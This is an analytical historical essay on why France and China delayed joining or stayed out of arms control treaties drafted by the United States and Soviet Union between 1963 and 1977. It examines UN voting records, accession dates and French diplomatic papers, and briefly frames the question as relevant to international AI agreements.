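# Why France and China stayed out of the arms treaties drafted by the United States and the Soviet Union, and what this suggests for AI agreements

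## The treaties, their two authors and the two absent powers

Between 1963 and 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text of several arms control treaties, then opened them to all other states. France and the People's Republic of China stayed out of many of them. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, so they were among the few states whose arsenals such treaties could limit. They joined some of the treaties 12 to 28 years late and have never joined others. Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) raise a similar problem whenever a state whose companies build the most advanced models has no part in the drafting. The Cold War cases are useful because they are old enough to provide decades of later conduct to study.

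### What the treaties forbid

Six treaties matter here.

- Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963. Parties may not set off nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, according to the US Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. They may go on testing underground, so long as no radioactive debris leaves their territory.
- Outer Space Treaty, January 1967. Parties may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or station them on the Moon or elsewhere in space.
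- Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), July 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of their nuclear material. States with nuclear weapons promise not to hand them on, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty counts as a nuclear-weapon state any country that exploded a device before 1967, so France and China could have joined and kept their bombs.
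- Seabed Treaty, February 1971. Parties may not place nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, and NTI's *Seabed Treaty*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds that the ban extends to structures built for storing, testing or launching them.
- Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972. Parties may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.
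- Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), May 1977. Parties may not manipulate natural processes as a weapon against another party if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe.

Most states that join a treaty early do so in two steps. A government first signs, which announces its intention to join, and later ratifies, which is its formal consent to be bound and often needs a vote in parliament. A government that did not sign in time can still join in a single step, called accession. *Signatories to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1971), an Australian government list, records that 97 governments had signed the NPT by 5 March 1970, the day it came into force, after which the rest could only accede.

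The papers go to a depositary, a government or official that keeps the original text and records who has joined. The Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* lists the British, Soviet (now Russian) and American governments as the NPT's three depositaries. The Seabed Treaty also has three, while ENMOD has only the UN Secretary-General. Having three depositaries meant that a government Washington did not recognise could sign in Moscow, and vice versa.

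### How a text reached everyone else

Most of these texts passed through a disarmament committee in Geneva that the two superpowers had designed. In December 1961 the American delegate, Adlai Stevenson, told a UN General Assembly committee that the American and Soviet delegations had drafted a joint resolution on a new negotiating body. The Assembly approved it, and the new body, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, first met on 14 March 1962.

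The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the First Meeting* (1962) suggests that the United States and the Soviet Union would run the committee. The two countries jointly submitted the rules of procedure. The daily chair rotated among all members, but the American and Soviet representatives became "permanent co-Chairmen", and the next meeting's chairman would normally consult them about its business. India's delegate, V. K. Krishna Menon, would have been content to leave the chairmanship to the two of them. The delegate of the United Arab Republic (Egypt) saw some shortcomings in the arrangement but did not oppose it. The other members added only the working hours, from ten to one o'clock, which Nigeria suggested. The delegates settled all this in fifteen minutes, behind closed doors. In 1969 the committee took in new members and became the Conference of the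 Committee on Disarmament, but the co-chairmen remained until a reform in 1978–79.

Usually, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text in private and brought it to the Geneva committee as one joint draft or two identical ones. They accepted some changes there. The General Assembly then passed a resolution commending the treaty, which was then opened for signature.

*Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes how the Seabed Treaty went through each of these stages. In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed to ban all military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast. In May the United States proposed to ban only nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons, but beyond three miles. The Soviet draft would have outlawed the submarine surveillance systems that the United States fixed to the ocean floor and thought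 essential to its defence. The two governments talked privately in Geneva, the United States consulted its NATO allies, and on 7 October 1969 the two governments submitted a joint draft to the committee. They revised it three times in response to other states before the Assembly approved it on 7 December 1970. The final treaty bans only nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons, as the United States had proposed, and applies beyond 12 miles, as the Soviet Union had proposed.

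Other governments could change many of the seabed treaty's secondary provisions, but not the scope of its ban. Coastal states obtained an article saying that nothing in the treaty prejudged disputes over the law of the sea, and small states obtained the right to ask for help in checking a suspected violation. Sweden wanted a pledge to continue negotiating on the seabed, and the final text includes one. Pakistan wanted the ban to cover conventional weapons too, but its delegate, Mr. Mehdi, told the General Assembly's First Committee that without agreement between the big powers, the world community "has perforce to be satisfied" with the narrower draft (UN General Assembly, *General Assembly Twenty-Fourth Session Official Records*, 1969).

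ENMOD followed the same pattern even more closely. *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), dates the American–Soviet decision to hold talks to July 1974. After three rounds of discussion, the two delegations submitted identical texts to the Geneva committee in August 1975. The committee negotiated a modified text and agreed understandings on four articles. Some delegations tried and failed to clarify or remove the condition that effects be "widespread, long-lasting or severe", which leaves smaller acts of environmental warfare outside the ban.

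The United States and the Soviet Union also submitted identical drafts of the NPT in Geneva, in August 1967. The Biological Weapons Convention began with two different drafts in 1969, a British one covering only biological weapons and a Soviet one that also covered chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did not submit identical texts until August 1971.

The other two treaties fit the pattern less well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a test ban among themselves since 1958. Their conference ended in January 1962, but UNODA's *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970) records that they carried on in a sub-committee of the Geneva committee with the same three members. The text of the treaty came from talks in Moscow. On 15 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American and British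 negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, that he would allow no inspections and withdrew the two or three he had offered earlier. Harriman's telegram, quoted in the *Editorial Note* on that meeting from the Office of the Historian (which publishes the State Department's old files), reports that they replied that they would prefer a complete ban but could agree to one in three environments without inspection. The negotiators' joint communiqué, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, announced that they had initialled the treaty ten days later. The three governments signed it on 5 August. Other states received a finished document, with no round of amendments in Geneva and no Assembly vote beforehand. France was absent from the talks but was discussed there. The Office of the Historian's list of the Moscow telegrams includes a private session with the Soviet foreign minister,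 Andrei Gromyko, on the "French issue".

The Outer Space Treaty departs from the route in the opposite direction, because more states helped draft it. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate drafts to the UN's outer space committee on 16 June 1966, according to the US Department of State's *Outer Space Treaty*, and the committee's 28-member legal subcommittee did much of the drafting that summer. The superpowers still had a special position. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 1966 from the Permanent Representative* (1966), the American ambassador mentions that the Soviet mission was among the first he had consulted, in May, and bilateral talks dealt with some of the points that the subcommittee left open. The General Assembly adopted the text unanimously that December. The Outer Space Treaty is the weakest case of the six if a superpower-drafted treaty means one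 whose operative text the two governments agreed between themselves before anyone else could amend it.

### France's empty seat and China's missing one

The eighteen-member disarmament committee opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962 with seventeen delegations. The United States and the Soviet Union had included France as a member, but France chose not to attend, for reasons it gave publicly at the time. Its seat stayed empty for as long as the American and Soviet co-chairmen presided. France could still respond to the drafts elsewhere. It was a permanent member of the UN Security Council, could speak and vote on every text that reached the General Assembly, and belonged to NATO, which Washington consulted about the seabed treaty.

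China's case was quite different. When the Communists won the civil war in 1949 and founded the People's Republic in Beijing, the defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taipei, on Taiwan, and kept China's place at the United Nations. Beijing therefore had no delegate in the Assembly that set up the Geneva committee, and no seat on the committee either. On 25 October 1971 the Assembly adopted resolution 2758, which recognised Beijing's representatives as the only lawful ones of China and expelled Taipei's. The vote was 76 to 35 with 17 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Letter Dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (1971). Mehdi's wording two years earlier had reflected the difference between the two countries, when he regretted the "non-participation" of France and the "absence" of the People's Republic.

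Beijing could still have joined the treaties. The Seabed Treaty was open to "all States", whether or not they belonged to the UN, and Moscow, one of its depositaries, recognised the People's Republic. Exclusion explains Beijing's lack of influence over the wording but does not by itself explain a refusal to join.

Taipei cast every UN General Assembly vote recorded for "China" before 25 October 1971, including those on the Outer Space Treaty, the NPT and the Seabed Treaty. After that date the name means Beijing. Taipei had no nuclear weapons and no authority over Beijing's, so its votes are not evidence of Beijing's position. For example, the General Assembly's *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* (1970) records Taipei's vote for the Seabed Treaty as a "Y" next to China, and has an "A", for abstention, next to France.

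Lists of signatures need the same care, because Taipei signed the test ban in 1963, the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, the NPT in 1968 and the Seabed Treaty in 1971. It ratified the Seabed Treaty in February 1972, four months after losing its UN seat. It could do so because the United States was a depositary and recognised Taipei until the end of 1978. The US Department of State's *Status of the Seabed Disarmament Treaty* reproduces Beijing's statement on acceding in 1991, which declared Taipei's signature and ratification "null and void". The United Nations Treaty Series contains a similar, earlier statement that Beijing made when it joined the Outer Space Treaty.

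Record-keepers have handled this differently. FAS lists "China (Taiwan)" and the People's Republic separately in its table for the Seabed Treaty. The State Department has a single line for China, with Beijing's date, and puts Taipei in a note. UNODA's database gives Moscow as the place where Taipei signed and ratified the test ban. That is almost certainly wrong, because the Soviet government did not recognise Taipei and the note quoted in the same entry comes from the American depositary's records.

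### Three possible reasons

France and the People's Republic of China may have stayed out because they objected to who wrote the treaties, because they objected to what the treaties said, or because the treaties would have hampered their weapons programmes.

The French and Chinese weapons programmes seem to be a strong explanation for why the two countries stayed out of the test ban, which opened for signature fourteen months before China's first nuclear explosion. The programmes explain their absence from the NPT much less well, because that treaty would have let both countries keep their arsenals. It is also unclear what either would have given up by joining the seabed ban or ENMOD. If the programmes were the only reason, we would expect France and China to have stayed out of the test ban but joined most of the other treaties without much delay.

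France and China were not alone in resenting the treaties' authors. In the same 1969 speech, Mehdi declined to co-sponsor a Swedish resolution against nuclear tests, though Pakistan would vote for it, because it sought to impose obligations on states "excluded from the negotiations" that had created them. China also signed some arms agreements early. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008) includes a protocol to the Latin American nuclear-free-zone treaty, which China signed in August 1973, less than two years after it entered the UN. China's signature fits the idea that authorship mattered, because Latin American states had written that treaty. It also fits the other explanation, because the protocol left China free to build and test its own weapons.

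A government's objections to a treaty's text are hard to separate from its objections to the two powers that drafted it, because those powers decided what the text would cover. The seabed ban does not cover conventional military equipment, largely because the United States wanted to keep its surveillance systems on the ocean floor. A government that called the ban too narrow was objecting to an article of the treaty and, whether or not it said so, to the private bargain that had produced it.

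## What the treaty registers and votes show

The table gives votes and accession dates for the six treaties, which are the easiest evidence about France and China to check. A vote of 104–2–2 means 104 in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. The number in brackets is the accession lag, the number of years between the treaty's opening for signature and the country becoming a party.

| Treaty and opening date | General Assembly vote | France's vote | Beijing's part in the vote | France became a party | China became a party |
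|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | None before signature | None | None (no UN seat) | Not a party | Not a party |
| Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | Unanimous | In favour | None (no UN seat) | August 1970 (3.5) | December 1983 (16.9) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 95–4–21 | Abstained | None (no UN seat) | August 1992 (24.1) | March 1992 (23.7) |
| Seabed Treaty, February 1971 | 104–2–2 | Abstained | None (no UN seat) | Not a party | February 1991 (20.0) |
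| Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | 110–0–1 | Almost certainly abstained | Probably did not vote | September 1984 (12.5) | November 1984 (12.6) |
| ENMOD, May 1977 | 96–8–30 | Abstained | Did not vote | Not a party | June 2005 (28.1) |

When a treaty has three depositaries, a government can file its papers in the three capitals on different days, so the dates in lists of parties sometimes differ by a few days or weeks. The table uses the earliest date.

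China's lag on ENMOD, measured from the first signatures to its accession, is 28.1 years. The Dutch government's treaty database dates the first signatures to 18 May 1977 and China's accession to 8 June 2005. France is not listed, so its lag is still growing and passed 49 years in May 2026.

### How France and China voted

France did not vote against any of the five treaties that came before the Assembly. It joined the unanimous vote for the Outer Space Treaty and abstained on at least three of the other four. On the NPT, the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) lists France among 21 abstainers, along with India, Brazil, Argentina and Spain. On the Seabed Treaty, only Ecuador abstained with France. On ENMOD, France was one of 30 abstainers and the only NATO member that did not vote in favour.

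France was probably the one country that abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the Biological Weapons Convention. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Bacteriological Weapons and Their Destruction* (1972) gives the count as 110–0–1 in a footnote, without naming the country that abstained. A few minutes later, the Assembly voted on a companion resolution about chemical weapons. The count was the same, and the published note to that resolution names France as the only abstainer.

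But French abstentions on disarmament texts were not rare. The UN General Assembly's *96th Plenary Meeting* (1976) contains recorded votes on eight disarmament resolutions from the afternoon of 10 December 1976, the day the Assembly dealt with ENMOD. France abstained on five, including a call for a complete test ban, a proposed nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia and a resolution on the first review of the NPT. The superpowers did not write all of these texts, and they also abstained on the call for a complete test ban. France's abstention on ENMOD is therefore weak evidence about its view of ENMOD in particular.

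Beijing held China's UN seat for only two of the six treaties, ENMOD and the Biological Weapons Convention. It did not vote on ENMOD, and the UN's voting record is blank for China and eleven other members. For the Biological Weapons Convention, the best evidence is again the companion resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1971) also has a blank beside China. Beijing had held the seat for less than two months by then, and an inexperienced delegation might have had practical reasons for not voting.

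On the afternoon of the ENMOD vote in 1976, China's delegates voted for three resolutions supporting nuclear-weapon-free zones, one each for Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. They voted against the call for a complete test ban and the resolution on the NPT review. They did not vote on the remaining three, including ENMOD. The delegation was in the hall and willing to vote no, so it seems to have chosen not to vote on ENMOD. Not voting did not always mean hostility to the subject, since China also did not vote on a study of nuclear-weapon-free zones in general, despite supporting the three specific zones.

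The Assembly endorsed the test ban only after the treaty had opened for signature. Its resolution noted the treaty "with approval" and called on all states to join. *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that the Assembly's main political committee had backed this appeal by 97 votes to one, with Albania against and ten delegations absent. It described the appeal as clearly directed at France and China, neither of which had signed, but did not say how France voted.

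Beijing had no seat at the United Nations in 1963, so it could not respond there to the organization's appeal to join the test ban treaty. Taipei's delegate responded instead, during a debate over which government should represent China. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1963, he cited Beijing's opposition to the test ban, along with the Korean War and the border dispute with India, as grounds for keeping it out of the organization.

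Beijing's lack of a UN seat explains only a small part of China's delays in joining these treaties. After Beijing entered the UN on 25 October 1971, China still took about 12 years to join the Outer Space Treaty, 19 for the Seabed Treaty and 20 for the NPT.

### Treaties with other authors

If France and China stayed out because of who wrote the treaties, we would expect them to have joined treaties by other authors sooner and to have been slow to join everything the superpowers wrote.

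France's early acceptance of the Outer Space Treaty seems to break the second rule. France signed in September 1967, eight months after the treaty opened, and ratified in August 1970. A total lag of three and a half years is unremarkable for a treaty that needs ratification. But the case is a weaker counter-example than it appears, because the superpowers shared the drafting with a UN subcommittee that included France. France had helped to write the treaty and had no plans to put bombs into orbit, so its early acceptance could be explained by either authorship or weapons programmes. China, which had no part in the drafting and no weapons in orbit, waited almost 17 years to join.

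The Treaty of Tlatelolco tests the first rule. Latin American states wrote it to create a nuclear-free zone in their region, and governments signed it in Mexico City in February 1967. Under its Protocol II, the nuclear powers promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. France and China both signed the protocol in the summer of 1973 and ratified it in 1974.

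That is faster than China joined any of the six superpower-drafted treaties, and much faster than France joined the NPT. But it still took both countries a little over seven years from the treaty's opening, and France was reluctant at first. In December 1970 the UN General Assembly voted 104–0–12 to urge the nuclear powers to sign Protocol II. The French edition of that day's record, *1919e séance plénière* (UN General Assembly, 1970), lists France among the twelve abstainers, with the Soviet Union and several of its allies. By the 1976 meeting France and China had joined, and both voted for a similar resolution, which passed 119–0–14 with the Soviet Union abstaining again.

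For this treaty, the Soviet Union was in the same position as France and China were for the other six. Other governments had written a text about nuclear weapons and asked it to sign. It did not become a party until January 1979, almost 12 years after the treaty opened. The United States, which had not written the text either, joined in 1971. Nuclear powers can evidently be slow to accept rules that other countries wrote, even when those countries are not superpowers.

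The same treaty has a Protocol I, for outside countries with territory inside the zone. It would have kept nuclear weapons out of French Guiana and the French Caribbean islands, and France did not ratify it until 1992. France therefore took about 25 years to ratify Protocol I, compared with about 7 for the other protocol. The same Latin American governments wrote both, so authorship cannot explain the difference. The more likely explanation is that Protocol I applied to French territory.

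Two later treaties offer a different comparison because France and China both took part in negotiating them in Geneva. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Both countries signed it on the day it opened, 13 January 1993. France ratified it about two years later, in March 1995, and China about four years later, in April 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Both countries signed it on the day it opened, 24 September 1996. France ratified it in April 1998. China has never ratified it, so under the definition used for the other treaties, China has stayed out.

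Both countries signed these two treaties far more promptly than any in the table. Something besides their role in the drafting had changed by the 1990s, because they were also joining old treaties that they had no part in writing. They joined the NPT, whose text had not changed since 1968, less than a year before they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Helping to write a treaty also does not guarantee that a government will join it. China helped to write the 1996 test ban and signed it at once but, like the United States, has not ratified it.

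### Other governments that objected

Many governments besides France and China had complaints about how the superpowers made treaties. Their later actions give some idea of how much such complaints mattered.

Kuwait is the clearest case. In the 1970 debate on the Seabed Treaty, its delegate, Mr. Khanachet, said that every state should have an equal chance to take part at every stage of making a treaty, including the drafting. He thought the text should have gone to the Assembly's committee on the seabed, which could have examined it paragraph by paragraph. In the French edition of the record, he warned against treating certain treaties as the "chasse réservée" (private hunting ground) of the great powers or a limited number of countries. He said this would divide the UN and damage the equality of states set out in its Charter.

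Kuwait abstained in the committee vote to make this point, then voted for the treaty in the full Assembly while reserving its position on whether to sign.

Indonesia did much the same. Its delegate, Mr. Sharif, complained that the Geneva committee admitted no observers, so his government first saw the text when the committee's report reached New York at the start of the session. That left too little time to study the 12-mile limit, which mattered greatly to a country of more than 13,000 islands. He concluded that a wider ban was not yet possible and that this imperfect one was a starting point. Indonesia voted yes, but he added that the vote did not commit it to signing.

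In 1976 Kuwait went further and voted against ENMOD. It gave no reason in the full Assembly that day. The Dutch government's database lists Kuwait as acceding on 2 January 1980, fifteen days before the United States, which had co-written the treaty, ratified it. If Kuwait still objected to the drafting, that objection kept it out for less than three years.

Mexico also voted against ENMOD, and it did explain its vote. Its delegate, Miguel Marín Bosch, told the UN General Assembly that not a word of the first article, which sets the scope of the ban, had changed since the superpowers submitted identical drafts. One superpower had indicated from the outset that the article was "not subject to negotiation", and the other had supported that position. The Geneva committee had spent much of 1976 obtaining changes to other parts of the text, but he called almost all of them "purely cosmetic". He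 also pointed out that the Soviet Union's 1974 draft had proposed a complete ban.

Marín Bosch's complaint about procedure was also about content. He rewrote the first article in positive terms to show that it gave each party the right to use environmental modification as a weapon against another party, so long as the effects were not widespread, long-lasting or severe. The drafters had defined "widespread" as covering several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as lasting several months, or about a season. Mexico wanted to delete the qualifying words, but they were in the one article that the co-chairmen would not reopen.

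Marín Bosch also disputed what the votes for ENMOD meant. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had two draft resolutions. The superpowers preferred the one that would open the treaty for signature, while the other would send the text to governments for further study. The superpowers won a vote to take up their draft first, with 59 delegations in favor and 61 voting against or abstaining. The committee then adopted that draft by 89 votes to 11, with 25 abstentions, and decided by 49 to 42, with 35 abstentions, not to vote on the other. Marín Bosch attributed many of the yes votes to an intense campaign by the superpowers and said time would tell whether as many states would ratify.

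He has largely been proved right. Of the 96 governments that voted for ENMOD in the full Assembly, only about 45 have joined. About eight of the 30 that abstained have also joined, as have two of the eight that voted against, Kuwait and Panama. These counts could be off by one or two because the two Germanys and the two Yemens have since merged. Mexico has never joined. Bolivia co-sponsored the resolution that opened the treaty, spoke in its favour before the vote and signed on the first day, but never ratified.

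These figures make France's absence from ENMOD much less striking. Four other countries that belonged to NATO in 1976 (Iceland, Luxembourg, Portugal and Turkey) are also not parties, although all four voted for the treaty and signed it on the first day. China took 28 years to join, but some countries took longer. Nicaragua signed in August 1977 and ratified in September 2007, and Honduras and Cameroon acceded in 2010 and 2011. Honduras is unlikely to have waited 33 years in protest against superpower drafting. Many governments probably felt no urgency to join because they neither had nor feared the weapon that the treaty covered.

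The NPT is a better test because almost every state has joined it and staying out was unusual. Sixty-two countries signed on the day it opened, according to a note published with the text of the UN General Assembly (1968) resolution. Even for the NPT, a government's vote in the Assembly was a poor guide to whether it later joined. Israel and Pakistan both voted for the NPT and have never joined. Zambia voted against it and told the Assembly in 1976 that it still could not join, but it did join in 1991, a year before France and China.

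### What can be inferred from so few cases

Superpower drafting alone does not predict that a state will stay out. Dozens of governments that had not helped draft the treaties joined them, including some that had complained about their exclusion. France itself joined one of the six within four years. But France and China were slow to join, or stayed out of, nearly all of them, while the typical objector was slow on one or two. This pattern is equally compatible with a general objection to the superpowers as drafters and a general reluctance to accept limits on weapons, since both countries, unlike Kuwait, were building nuclear arsenals.

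A vote count cannot distinguish between those two explanations, because governments can cast the same vote for quite different reasons. Only Peru and El Salvador voted against the Seabed Treaty. Peru's delegate, Mr. de Soto, said that the text was hardly a disarmament measure, since it allowed nuclear weapons inside the coastal zone, where none yet existed. El Salvador's delegate, Mr. Galindo Pohl, supported the aim and was pleased that the great powers had agreed. His main objections were that the text favoured some countries' claims in the law of the sea and that its drafting was faulty. It is just as hard to tell from the roll call why France and Ecuador abstained.

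The number of cases is also small. Six treaties and two countries give twelve decisions, but these were not independent. France and China joined the Biological Weapons Convention within seven weeks of each other in 1984, and the NPT within five months in 1992. If a change in world politics prompted both governments to join, each pair of accessions is closer to one case than two. China's absence from every treaty on the list until December 1983 may likewise reflect a single policy rather than five or six separate refusals.

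## The reasons France gave, in public and in its files

France explained some of its refusals publicly, and one internal Foreign Ministry note on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is also available. Governments choose their public reasons to suit an audience, so internal papers are usually better evidence of motive. But officials seldom restate a policy in these papers when their colleagues already know it.

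### De Gaulle, the test ban and the Geneva seat

Charles de Gaulle, president from 1959 to 1969, set French policy more than a year before the test ban opened for signature. When France declined its seat in Geneva in March 1962, his government said it hoped that the powers able to make a real contribution to disarmament would later discuss it among themselves. Those powers were the four countries that then had nuclear weapons. De Gaulle wanted them to start with the missiles and aircraft that carried the bombs.

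De Gaulle responded to the test ban at a press conference on 29 July 1963, four days after negotiators initialled it in Moscow. He argued that the ban would do little to reduce the nuclear threat, because the United States and the Soviet Union would keep their weapons and could build more. He said France would therefore go on building its own.

De Gaulle openly tied his refusal to join the test ban to the French weapons programme, so there is little point in looking for a hidden motive. France had exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960 but did not yet have a hydrogen bomb. It first tested one on 24 August 1968, in the open air over the Pacific, which the treaty would have forbidden.

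France's explanation for its empty seat on the Geneva disarmament committee changed over time. *The French touch on disarmament*, a January 1980 article in The Christian Science Monitor written from the French side, describes France's proposal to reform the committee. Others told the French that they would never get rid of the American and Soviet co-chairmen, and urged them not to make their removal a condition of taking part. "We stood firm", the writer adds. France took its seat after the reform of 1978–79 ended the co-chairmanship.

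The reformed committee had 40 members, more than twice as many as the one France had turned down. If France had still mainly wanted a small meeting of nuclear powers, as in 1962, the new committee would have suited it even less. So by the late 1970s the chairmanship seems to have mattered to France in its own right. The article is weaker evidence about the 1960s, because its writer was defending France's record on disarmament and describing the policy of a later president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who had gone to the General Assembly in the spring of 1978 to propose a new approach.

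Ending the co-chairmanship also did not make France accept the treaties the co-chairmen had already drafted. France took another 13 years to join the NPT and never joined the Seabed Treaty or ENMOD.

### What Bérard told the Assembly about the NPT

France stayed out of the debate on the NPT in the General Assembly's political committee in the spring of 1968. Its UN ambassador, Armand Bérard, explained why to the full Assembly on 12 June, the day of the vote. *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), an internal note of 10 July by disarmament officials at the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a summary of his speech.

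Bérard said that for France the real issue was effective nuclear disarmament. His delegation would therefore abstain, and France would not sign. He added that France neither condemned the treaty nor advised others to sign it. He said that France, like other countries, did not want atomic weapons to spread, and that in this area it would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it".

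France refused to join the NPT but promised to act like a party to it, which suggests that it did not object to the treaty's central rule, that countries with the bomb should not help others to get it. The promise also carried little risk. It gave other governments no legal claim against France, and France could withdraw it without having to leave a treaty.

Bérard's reason doesn't fully explain why France stayed out of the NPT, which was one of the few treaties that did mention nuclear disarmament. All its parties promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. France could have said that this promise was too weak, as many governments believed, but it is harder to see how staying out would strengthen it. As a party, France could have pressed the superpowers to keep the promise.

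### What the ministry wrote for itself

Most of the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs note is about how the United States and the Soviet Union won the vote. When the Assembly resumed its session on 24 April, the two governments proposed a resolution that simply approved their text and recommended signing it. The resolution had 20 sponsors. The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, asked the other delegations not to hold out for perfection. Opposition had weakened since the previous autumn but was still too strong for the near-unanimity that the superpowers wanted, so they began to make concessions.

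They softened the resolution twice in May. On May 31 they also changed the treaty, mainly in response to suggestions from Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons.

- The preamble now stated an intention to end the nuclear arms race "at the earliest possible date", and repeated the UN Charter's rule against the threat or use of force.
- The article on civilian nuclear energy now covered equipment and materials as well as information, and mentioned the needs of developing regions.
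- The article on peaceful nuclear explosions, which some governments then hoped to use for engineering work, put more weight on an international body that would arrange them.

The French officials called these concessions "more apparent than real", and they were mostly right. None of the changes affected which countries could have nuclear weapons or set a date for disarmament. The wording on the arms race went into the preamble, which creates no obligations. The strongest counter-example is the article on civilian energy, which gave developing countries a broader claim to nuclear equipment. Mexico, whose suggestions the superpowers accepted in 1968, made nearly the same complaint about ENMOD eight years later.

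According to the note, the changes gave a number of delegations under strong Soviet and American pressure a "pretext" to support the treaty. Italy and Romania had been the more vigorous critics within the two alliances. Italy became a co-sponsor, and the number of sponsors rose to 46. Romania decided to support the treaty at the last moment.

African states resisted most stubbornly, and the officials thought their resistance had little to do with the treaty. These states were angry about the great powers' attitude to South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa ruled under an old international mandate. In the end, 13 of them supported the treaty and 12 intended to abstain.

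These judgements are sharper than anything in the ministry's summary of Bérard's speech, according to which he neither accused anyone of applying pressure nor dismissed the late changes to the text. But the officials recorded no different reason for staying out. They repeated his argument about disarmament without irony and described France's distance from the debate as a choice it had made at the outset.

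The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs note does not discuss French nuclear weapons. This should not count for much, because reporting on a session in New York did not require re-examining French policy. There is a better clue in the archive summary from the Wilson Center, the American research institute that published the note in translation. The summary states that Bérard's position followed recommendations by Francis Perrin, the high commissioner of France's atomic energy commission, which developed the bomb. The nuclear establishment therefore had a part in the decision, although this does not show which of the treaty's provisions, if any, worried Perrin.

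Another passage makes it seem less likely that France planned to act on its argument about disarmament. When the NPT opened for signature, the Soviet Union sent all governments a list of nine further measures. One proposed that all the nuclear powers discuss ending production of nuclear weapons and destroying their stocks, which was close to what Bérard had just called the real issue. The French officials mentioned it as one item among others "of uneven interest", many of them familiar, and did not suggest that France should respond. They may have thought the offer was propaganda, but if France had been looking for a way into talks on nuclear disarmament, we might expect them to have shown more interest.

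The officials were also interested in which countries the treaty would bind. By 10 July, no non-nuclear country that could soon have built a bomb had signed. India and Brazil opposed the treaty, while Japan and Italy were waiting for a conference of non-nuclear states in September. West Germany was also delaying, and wanted guarantees about American protection, a possible European nuclear force and the inspection of its civilian industry. The officials expected that West Germany would find it hard to avoid signing, because the Soviet Union saw the treaty as mainly about West Germany.

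France probably welcomed that outcome, because a neighbour it had fought in two world wars would give up nuclear weapons without France having to sign anything. This would explain why Bérard took care not to advise other governments against the treaty, though the explanation does not appear in the note.

Staying out also seems to have done France little harm at the UN. The ministry believed that many non-nuclear delegations had liked Bérard's arguments but did not dare to make them themselves, and that the nuclear powers were pleased with his promise. Officials are likely to be generous when they describe how their own ambassador's speech was received, but they also recorded a more factual claim, that no delegation had criticised France's position in committee.

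### The Seabed Treaty

No French delegate spoke about the Seabed Treaty in the full Assembly on 7 December 1970. The record shows four countries explaining their votes beforehand and Chile explaining its vote afterwards (United Nations, 1970). Several speakers referred to longer statements they had made in the First Committee, which held its general debate on disarmament from 2 to 16 November. If France explained its abstention at the UN, it most likely did so in that committee.

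A later French account does give reasons. *Traité de désarmement sur le fond des mers et des océans (1971)* is a 2021–22 study by the Académie de marine, a French learned society separate from the school for naval officers. It says France criticised the treaty because the system of control was not independent enough of states and because the treaty would do nothing to stop the arms race. The study does not quote any French official or date the criticism, so this is second-hand evidence from half a century later.

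The complaint about control had some basis. Under the treaty, a government that suspects a violation first discusses it with the government concerned. Other parties can join in, an inspection of the suspicious object may follow, and the dispute can go to the UN Security Council. The treaty set up no permanent inspectorate, and only a few countries had the technology to examine the deep seabed.

Canada had proposed a less state-centred method, under which governments could ask for the UN Secretary-General's help in checking a suspicion. India's delegate, Mr. Sen, told the First Committee on 12 November that an overwhelming majority of coastal states favoured the idea, according to the United Nations (1970) record. The final draft instead allowed verification through "appropriate international procedures" within the UN, but did not define them.

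But other governments with similar worries found the revised article good enough. In the United Nations (1970) record of 6 November, Italy's delegate, Mr. Vinci, told the committee the new text had dispelled his government's misgivings about verification. Ethiopia's delegate, Mr. Tseghe, thought it eased a legitimate concern, because any country could now carry out checks with another party's help or through the UN. Ethiopia had far more reason than France to fear a system that favoured countries with submarines and deep-sea equipment.

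The complaint about the arms race was even more common. Sen said that every agreement so far had been a partial measure of "non-armament", which kept weapons out of places that had none but removed no existing weapons. He thought the result was "an illusion of progress". Vinci made the same distinction and warned against using general disarmament as an alibi. Nigeria's delegate, Mr. Ogbu, regretted that the draft did not ban conventional weapons from the seabed.

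India, Italy, Ethiopia and Nigeria all voted for the treaty anyway, so the belief that it was not real disarmament cannot alone explain France's abstention.

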